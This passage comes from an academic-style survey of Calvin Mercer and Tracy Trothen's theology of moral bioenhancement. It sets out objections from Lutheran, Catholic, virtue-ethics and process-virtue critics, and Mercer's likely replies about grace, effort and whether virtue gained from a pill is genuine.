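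Mercer has taken different positions on whether technology carries values. In the 2020 article, he says that his use of Hefner's idea assumes an "instrumental" view, on which technology is value-neutral and has good effects if people guide it well. In the ethics chapter of their book, which appeared online five months later, Mercer and Trothen write that "Technology itself is value laden" because it promotes efficiency and utility. They say that a dishwasher, for example, adds to its owner's desire for more machines that get things done quickly. The change probably came from Trothen, since they quote an earlier work of hers in which she makes the same point and credits it to Herbert Marcuse, Jürgen Habermas and Michel Foucault. Later in the chapter they make a weaker claim that someone with an instrumental view could accept, that technology is not neutral "in the hands of human beings with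 worldviews".

The stronger version matters for moral bioenhancement. If a drug is neutral, a user with good intentions has little to worry about except whether it works and its side effects. But if technology promotes efficiency whatever its users intend, people who take a pill for patience may come to think of patience as something to acquire quickly, even though being patient involves being willing to wait.

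Mercer could give up the claim that technology is neutral and still hold that it can be a means of grace. A doctor's hands aren't neutral either, since years of training have prepared them for healing. Hefner's conditions could apply to how people design a technology as well as how they use it. But Mercer would then have to accept that some technologies are poor means of grace even when well-meaning people use them.

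### Study, effort and wisdom

Religions already have slow methods for making people better. Mercer and Trothen describe believers who study sacred texts and doctrine from an early age, partly at home, and continue as adults in a community of faith. Religious leaders train for longer. In Hinduism and Buddhism, the relationship between teacher and student is central to keeping the tradition intact, and it is essential in traditional Zen. Hinduism includes discipline and study among its five observances. Mercer and Trothen also report that spirituality is associated with more altruism towards strangers. This association is weak evidence that religious practice improves people, because such practice may attract people who are already kind.

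This training is supposed to produce wisdom, which Mercer and Trothen distinguish from knowledge. Wisdom involves insight, judgement and self-knowledge, which are far more than a good memory or quick thinking. A drug that improved memory could help a student learn scripture by heart without making her wiser. The wisdom books of the ancient Near East deal with suffering, virtue and the meaning of life. In Buddhism, wisdom frees people by letting them see the true nature of things. Mercer and Trothen expect that religions may use cognitive enhancement in their teaching but leave the teaching of the deepest wisdom to parents and trusted leaders.

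They are less strict about this elsewhere in the chapter. They define prudence as wisdom and good judgement, then say that it could come from a pill, traditional methods or both. If wisdom requires self-knowledge, it is hard to see how a pill could supply it. At most, a pill might remove an obstacle, such as panic that keeps someone from thinking about what he has done.

A pill might also save effort, which matters especially in what Mercer and Trothen call the karmic religions, which include Hinduism and Buddhism. In these traditions, a person's actions affect the status of their next life, and good effort counts. Right effort is also one of the eight parts of the Buddhist path. Mercer and Trothen ask what would become of karma if a pill effectively eliminated effort. They suggest that these religions might reject the shortcut because they consider discipline and effort essential, or might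 welcome a quicker way to wisdom and morality because it would let their followers live more devoutly.

The question assumes a much stronger drug than anyone has. A man who takes something to dampen his anger still has to decide what to say to the person who provoked him. Buddhists usually explain right effort as the work of preventing and abandoning harmful states of mind and cultivating good ones, so the drug might do a little of this work and leave the rest to him. They might also start from the precept against intoxication, which Mercer and Trothen list but do not connect with the subject. A common explanation of the precept is that intoxicants make people careless, which would count against some drugs but perhaps not against one that made its user more attentive.

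Christians who emphasise grace have less reason to object to a virtue merely because it came easily, since they believe that God gives people help they have not earned. These Christians may still believe that God ordinarily forms people through practice and community, and that anyone who skips these misses something important. Mercer does not compare grace and karma in this way, but the comparison suggests that the same pill could raise different problems in different religions.

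### Whether a virtue from a pill is the same virtue

Mercer and Trothen ask whether the morality that a pill instils is the same as the morality that people achieve through long study with expert guidance. They leave the question open, as they do the choice between the two responses to lost effort, and say that they are speculating about all these possibilities. Their caution suits a textbook. In her 2024 review of *Religion and the Technological Future* for Reading Religion, Melanie Dzugan notes that they set out to identify a few useful themes rather than summarise whole religions, though she finds the tone optimistic about technology.

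Whether a drug can make someone more moral depends partly on what morality is, and Mercer and Trothen list three meanings without choosing one. If morality means acting in ways that conform to the virtues, a drug that leads someone to act generously makes her more moral. If it means the capacity for good ethical reasoning, a drug that improves concentration could help. But if it means "the discipline of being and becoming virtuous", practice is part of virtue, and no drug can replace it. Some critics of moral bioenhancement defend a view of this last kind, called process virtue.

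Mercer and Trothen want moral education and formation to continue alongside any drug. If someone took a drug while also studying, praying and practising patience, it would be hard to say afterwards which of these had made her patient. It is already hard to say where most people's patience comes from. Some people are placid by temperament and others have had to work at it, and religious teachers do not usually discount the patience of those who are naturally placid.

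Mercer and Trothen add, while admitting that it may sound cynical, that religious leaders have a financial interest in the matter. Pastors, priests, imams and swamis usually earn a salary, and teaching wisdom and morality is central to the job. They may resist a technology that could do this work, and may give theological reasons without noticing the economic one. So the tendency to self-serving behaviour is a reason to question the opponents of enhancement as well as its promoters, though people with something to lose can still have good arguments.

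### The forecast for liberal and conservative believers

Mercer and Trothen expect believers to divide over enhancement roughly along liberal-conservative lines. In their description, liberals think that God works through the natural world, have confidence in human goodness and are willing to revise tradition. Conservatives emphasise that people are fallen, and many think God brings peace and justice in spite of a sinful world. Mercer's own account combines a warning about sin that is close to the conservative position with a confidence in technology as a means of grace that is close to the liberal one.

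Mercer and Trothen predict that conservatives will be more inclined to refuse cognitive and moral enhancement. Families and religious institutions have always trained children and converts, and conservatives may not want to hand this task to methods they regard as secular. They may also see drugs as tampering with God's good creation, though they could come to see some enhancements as normal. Liberals are more open to science, but worries about justice and fair access could lead them to resist too.

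David Winyard, an engineering professor at a Christian college, called the continuum "ill-conceived" in his review of *Religion and the Technological Future* (Winyard, 2022). He said it amounted to predicting that some people will resist enhancement because their convictions make them resistant. He added that conservatives have sometimes driven change when they had to sacrifice stability to preserve something they valued more. The first complaint is a little unfair, because Mercer and Trothen do give reasons why conservatives might object to moral enhancement in particular. But they cite no survey of what believers think about it, and they allow that either group might accept or resist it, so hardly any outcome would prove them wrong.

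Winyard also accused the book of caricaturing religious belief, and one detail supports him. Mercer and Trothen write that conservatives in the monotheistic religions believe study and discipline will help them get into heaven. Many conservative Protestants would deny that, on the same grounds that Mercer finds in Paul. A strong belief in sin can also lead someone to favor moral bioenhancement, because a person who thinks people are deeply selfish has good reason to want a remedy, unless she also thinks that only God can provide one.

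### Pride and idolatry in the 2026 statement

In their earlier book, Mercer and Trothen used the Tower of Babel story to criticize people who want to rise above human limits. In his 2026 contribution to *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Calvin Mercer*, which defends the creation of posthuman beings, Mercer applies the story instead to people who are too attached to the human form as it is. He warns that concern for human beings can become pride in the species. He distinguishes affirming the unique worth of human beings before God from assuming that only beings in our present form could matter spiritually or morally.

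A critic could cite the story of Babel against people who take a drug to become morally superior to their neighbours, and Mercer could cite it against a critic who thinks God would never want human beings to become more than they are now. These uses are consistent, since both condemn self-importance. But if the story can be used against either side, it cannot settle much between them. Mercer claims only that his position is legitimate, not that Christian theology requires it.

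Mercer also warns his own side. He writes that some transhumanists expect technological progress to answer questions of meaning, dignity and hope on its own, and that in its extreme forms the movement risks turning technology into an idol. Enhancement does not guarantee a better future, and enhanced or posthuman beings would still need to work for justice and live in community. In his reply, Ted Peters agreed that technology cannot save people from sin.

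The warning about idols could also apply to moral bioenhancement. A believer who took a drug to help control her temper could thank God for it, as she might for any other medicine. But if she decided after a few months of good behaviour that she no longer needed God's forgiveness, she would be relying on the drug for something that, in Mercer's theology, only grace can give.

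## Theological critics of moral enhancement and where Mercer differs from them

Mercer helped publish several of the theologians who criticise moral bioenhancement. The 2017 collection he edited with Trothen has chapters by Celia Deane-Drummond and Todd Daly, who argue against it, and by James Helmer, who defends some forms of it. *Ethics, Religion, and Spiritual Health* (Trothen and Mercer 2022) gathers articles from a special issue of the journal *Religions*, including one by Ted Peters and another by Trothen, Michael Buttrey and Moira McQueen. Peters, a friendly critic, endorsed *Religion and the Technological Future*, comparing Mercer and Trothen to weather reporters forecasting a storm of theological problems.

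Most of the criticism appeared after Mercer and Trothen's chapter on moral bioenhancement, so readers usually have to infer Mercer's answers from that chapter and his other writing.

### Whether biology can reach what is wrong with people

Persson and Savulescu think the main moral problem is weakness of will. People know they should help the global poor, for example, but do not feel enough sympathy to do so when it would require a sacrifice. Paul describes a similar problem in Romans 7, where he says that he fails to do the good he wants to do. Martin Luther based much of his view of sin on that chapter, and Lindholm (2021) asks in *Is Moral Bioenhancement Permissible on Luther’s View of Sin and Redemption?* whether Luther could have accepted moral bioenhancement.

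For Luther, sin is a fault in the whole person's relation to God. The sinner is "curved in" on himself and turns even good things to selfish purposes. He cannot see how bad his condition is until God reveals it to him, and neither science nor moral philosophy can replace that revelation. If Luther is right, people lack knowledge of the good as well as the motivation to do it, and more sympathy would not give them that knowledge. Lindholm concludes that moral bioenhancement is "not radical enough" in its diagnosis or its remedy.

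Luther believed in moral training. He told Christians to drill themselves daily and recommended playful methods for teaching children. But he thought such efforts defeat themselves unless they come from faith and gratitude, which people cannot produce by trying. He also thought believers must struggle against sin every day. As Lindholm explains, a Christian who no longer feels this struggle has probably sunk deeper into sin. This is a problem for moral bioenhancement, because a man whose drug made patience effortless might mistake for progress a calm that Luther would have considered a warning.

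Daly drew on the theologians Karl Barth and Dietrich Bonhoeffer to reach a similar conclusion. According to Lindholm, he argued that people cannot grasp the depth of their immorality without God's revelation in Christ. *Will a Morality Pill Save Humanity?* (2017), a lecture abstract from the Christian bioethics centre CBHD, draws on the same two theologians. It grants that Persson and Savulescu are partly right about the human condition but holds that they overlook sin as its root.

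Mercer could accept much of this, since his reading of Paul gives him no reason to think that a drug could put anyone right with God. He would probably reply that Luther was asking about salvation, while moral bioenhancement is meant to improve conduct. Lindholm himself allows that enhancement might have a limited value in civic life, though he does not pursue the idea. Lutherans have long distinguished righteousness before God from the outward kind that lets neighbours live in peace, and Persson and Savulescu ask only for the outward kind. If an enhancer stopped someone from releasing a deadly virus, it would protect the potential victims whether or not that person had faith.

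A disagreement remains about what people know. Mercer and Trothen think people often lack the will to act on what they know, which is close to the diagnosis that Lindholm thinks Luther would reject. Mercer and Trothen also recognise that people can be blind to their own faults, especially when they have power and take their own experience as normal. But they expect education and contact with other perspectives to help, whereas Luther thought people needed God to show them what was wrong.

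Peters (2022) answers no to the question in his title, *Will Superintelligence Lead to Spiritual Enhancement?* He argues that intelligence has no built-in moral compass and that people can use more of it for good or evil. The Christian goal is love of God and neighbour, which clever and less clever people can share. A large rise in intelligence therefore need not bring anyone closer to sanctification.

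This is a good argument against people who expect intelligence to make humanity better, but Mercer is not one of them. He and Trothen had already written that "thinking better is no guarantee we will behave better". Their example is a young man with Asperger's syndrome whose very high IQ, they say, made it harder for him to get on with his peers. The example is weak, because social difficulty is part of the syndrome, and his may have had nothing to do with his intelligence.

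Peters's brief discussion of moral bioenhancement bears more directly on Mercer. He accepts that drugs can influence moral dispositions and even openness to spiritual things. But he thinks technological methods will most likely fall short, because a person has to take part willingly in becoming holy. He cites three other scholars in support:

- Lisa Fullam, a virtue ethicist, says that inborn traits are not a virtuous character, which people acquire only through self-discipline.
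- Gayle Woloschak, a Ukrainian Orthodox biologist, says that even if genetic technology gave people a moral head start, the outcome would still depend on their own will and on God.
- Ron Cole-Turner, a theologian, says that enhancement tends to feed the desire to expand the self, while becoming like God means giving oneself away in love. He concludes that using the technology is largely "a matter of indifference".

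None of these is a reason to refuse a modest enhancer. Mercer and Trothen hope for roughly this kind of head start when they say that such treatments may eventually "step up" people's capacity to be moral. Cole-Turner's worry also applies more to someone who wants a sharper memory than to someone who wants to be less selfish.

In his 2026 response in *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Calvin Mercer*, Peters wrote that technological progress "cannot save us from our sinful condition" and that Mercer was right about this. The wording is Peters's; Mercer's statement does not mention sin by name. Mercer would very likely agree about salvation, given what he has written about grace. The two seem to differ over sanctification, where Peters expects little from technology and Mercer thinks God can use it as a means of grace.

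### Whether virtue needs its usual history

Other critics are less concerned with salvation than with how people become good. In *The Myth of Moral Bio-Enhancement*, Deane-Drummond (2017) calls moral bioenhancement a myth because she regards it as a pale secular imitation of the Christian account of virtue. In that account, an understanding of what human life is for guides the development of the virtues. A drug might strengthen a feeling such as sympathy, but it could not give anyone that understanding.

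Helmer (2017), in *Enhancing Moral Goodness*, also starts from virtue but is more hopeful. He argues that some combinations of cognitive and moral enhancement could strengthen people's autonomy and so help them act better. He criticises Savulescu and his colleagues for defending moral enhancement on utilitarian grounds when virtue ethics would suit it better. Mercer is closer to Helmer. He and Trothen expect that religions may require spiritual disciplines alongside any drug. If they do, the religion could supply the purpose that Deane-Drummond finds missing.

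Michael Buttrey, an Anglican ethicist, develops the argument from virtue in his part of Trothen, Buttrey and McQueen's *Faster, Higher, More Moral* (2022). Persson and Savulescu say that biomedical methods would produce right action more reliably than moral education does, without restricting children's freedom any more than it does. Buttrey doubts that both can be true, because freedom is a major reason moral education is unreliable. A child who has learned to be honest can still decide to lie, and an enhanced child with the same freedom could too.

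This is a strong objection to anyone who promises near-perfect behaviour. But moral education also fails for reasons that have little to do with freedom. A boy with violent impulses may know that he should not hit people and still be unable to stop himself in time. Buttrey himself accepts that a drug for such impulses would not be very different from existing treatments for attention disorders or depression.

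Buttrey is more worried about genetic methods. The philosopher Mark Walker has proposed selecting or engineering genes that promote virtue, and suggested that children who received the wrong enhancements could go to "remedial camps". Buttrey finds this chilling. He points out that a person can reject her upbringing on her own, but needs help from doctors or drug companies to undo a genetic enhancement.

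Buttrey also draws on the philosopher Julia Annas, who describes virtue as an intelligent skill. Learners begin by imitating others, then come to understand what they are doing and may eventually surpass their teachers. Drug makers, by contrast, usually aim for uniform effects. A drug that suppressed racial aversion might be useful, but its user would still need to understand what tolerance requires. Mercer and Trothen could point to Hughes's idea of tailoring enhancements to each individual, which would make the effects less uniform. But even with a tailored dose, the user would still have to judge when to challenge a friend's remark and when to let it pass.

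The critics' preferred alternative, moral training, has problems as well. In an experiment at Princeton Seminary, students who were late to give a talk were less willing to help a man groaning in an alley, even when the talk was about the Good Samaritan. Sceptics cite such results as evidence that situations influence conduct more than character does. Buttrey replies that some people in these studies did act well, that students are too young for virtue to be common among them, and that those who hurried past may have been trying to keep a promise. These answers show that virtue could exist despite the experiments, but not that moral training reliably produces it.

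Process virtue goes further, holding that a virtue can be gained only through a process such as practice and reflection. Brummett and Crutchfield (2021), in *Two internal critiques for theists who oppose moral enhancement*, argue that this view conflicts with most theists' belief that God has always been perfectly good and so did not become good through a process. If God can be virtuous without a process, virtue does not always require one.

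Brummett and Crutchfield also accuse these theists of selfishness. Suppose a woman refuses a pill that would make her treat others better, because she wants to develop compassion through her own experience. She is putting her own character ahead of the people she could have helped, though her religion condemns selfishness.

Colgrove, McAllister and Rea replied in the same journal, Bioethics, with *Moral Enhancement, Acquired Virtue, and Theism*. They say that theists commonly regard God's goodness as only analogous to human virtue, since God is good by nature and human beings are not. A rule about how people become virtuous therefore need not apply to God. They add that Thomas Aquinas, perhaps the most prominent theist to write about virtue, thought God gives people some virtues directly rather than through practice. Aquinas called these "infused" virtues.

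They answer the charge of selfishness by arguing that people can use enhancement and still pursue virtue, just as a figure skater who takes performance-enhancing drugs still has to train. People also acquire virtues largely by helping others, so working on one's character need not mean neglecting other people. Since the pill does not exist, nobody has evidence that it would reduce suffering.

The reply resolves the contradiction but also weakens the case against shortcuts. Colgrove and his co-authors say that a genuine virtue would be just as valuable however a person acquired it, just as an influential book produced at the push of a button would be as good as the same book written over years. They conclude that people should pursue virtue "whether doing so involves accepting moral enhancement or not", a position Mercer could agree with.

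They still doubt that any pill could produce a complete virtue, because a virtuous person has to notice what matters in each situation and respond with the right feelings for the right reasons. This is a good argument against replacing moral formation with a drug, but not against using a drug to assist it.

Colgrove and colleagues also say that biotechnology cannot supply infused virtues, because these are gifts from God. Mercer has not addressed this question, though his claim that technology can be a means of grace might seem to suggest otherwise. He could point out that Catholics believe God infuses virtues through baptism, which uses ordinary water. But Catholics also believe that Christ instituted baptism for this purpose, and they have no such assurance about a drug. Mercer's position would be easier to defend if he claimed only that a drug can help people with the virtues they acquire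 by practice.

If God can give people virtues without making them passive, critics need to explain why a drug would be different. Di Ceglie (2025), in *Transhumanism vs. Theistic Ethics*, follows Aquinas in holding that God moves the will so that the person still freely consents and acts. Someone who takes an enhancer, by contrast, depends on experts whose methods she may not understand and whose motives she cannot easily check. She can ask other patients about a doctor, but a large company's motives are much harder to find out. Di Ceglie notes that Crutchfield, who helped make the charge of selfishness, has argued for giving everyone moral bioenhancement covertly.

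Di Ceglie's comparison of a perfectly good God with companies that may be corrupt is somewhat unfair. Believers have an obvious reason to prefer God, but they also accept help from imperfect people all the time. Still, Di Ceglie's distrust of those who control the technology is reasonable, and Mercer and Trothen share it when they read the Babel story as a warning to the powerful.

Di Ceglie's best example is James, a man who wants to become more generous. If James practises generosity, he has to learn how to deal with ingratitude, whether to give to beggars who are working for criminal gangs, and how to be generous to people he dislikes. He would learn none of this from a pill. Mercer would probably reply that James could take the pill and practise as well, and that a stronger wish to give might make him face these questions more often. Di Ceglie does not rule this out, since he says he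 is not trying to show that people should reject transhumanist projects.

### Whether Mercer gives believers a way to judge

If a drug can help only in some cases, believers need a way to tell which ones. David Winyard thought *Religion and the Technological Future* did not provide one. In *Book Reviews* (2022), he complained that Mercer and Trothen had left undone "the hard work of defining criteria" for the faithful in any tradition. He counted only 18 pages on the beliefs of the world's major religions in the chapter that introduces them, and said the book would leave "true believers cold".

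Winyard also doubted that the matter was as urgent as Mercer and Trothen claimed. He argued that people adapted to nuclear weapons and that believers can reject technologies that threaten what they value. The comparison with nuclear weapons does not help him much with moral bioenhancement, because Persson and Savulescu cite those weapons in their case for it.

Mercer and Trothen say they aim to pick out a few useful themes, which partly answers the complaint about length but not the one about criteria. In her review of *Religion and the Technological Future*, Melanie Dzugan notes that the pair intentionally say little about how religious communities deliberate about ethics, and that they quote Hughes without explaining how his Buddhism affects his transhumanism. A Buddhist student deciding whether to take a moral enhancer might have found that explanation more useful than Hughes's conclusions.

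Winyard overstates his case, because the chapter on moral bioenhancement does offer a criterion. Mercer and Trothen say that religions could judge an enhancement unacceptable once people "cease to care for others and the earth" and no longer give priority to good works. But Winyard is right that the criterion contains little doctrine, since an atheist could adopt it as written. A drug that made people generous but took away any wish to pray would meet it, though the drug would fail Peters's standard of love for both God and neighbour. Mercer and Trothen's broader standard of religious integrity would let Christians add love of God to the test, but Christians would have to find most of the doctrine elsewhere.

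Steve Lemke, a Baptist who reviewed *Religion and the Technological Future*, admired the book and was not troubled that it prescribes no particular path. He argued that a brain implant might change someone's behaviour but would not make her more moral, because morality requires free choice. This is close to Harris's objection, and both are strongest against a device that controls its user.

Buttrey's advice is more practical. He points out that many Christians venerate martyrs and some still become monks, but government agencies and drug companies are unlikely to fund research into enhancements that encourage martyrdom or monastic life. Parents may not want their children to be extremely generous, or so committed to justice that it gets in the way of a successful life. He therefore tells Christians to ask whether an enhancement is flexible enough to serve their own understanding of a good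 life or would draw them into its designers' idea of one. Unlike Mercer and Trothen's test, this is a question believers could begin to ask before anyone had taken the drug.

Mercer and Trothen's idea of co-design would fit well with this advice. A church that helped design an enhancement could ask for a drug that made people more willing to give away their savings, although companies might not want to make it. Buttrey, McQueen and Trothen conclude that medically safe enhancements may be theologically justifiable as a supplement to other kinds of moral improvement, which is close to Mercer's own position.
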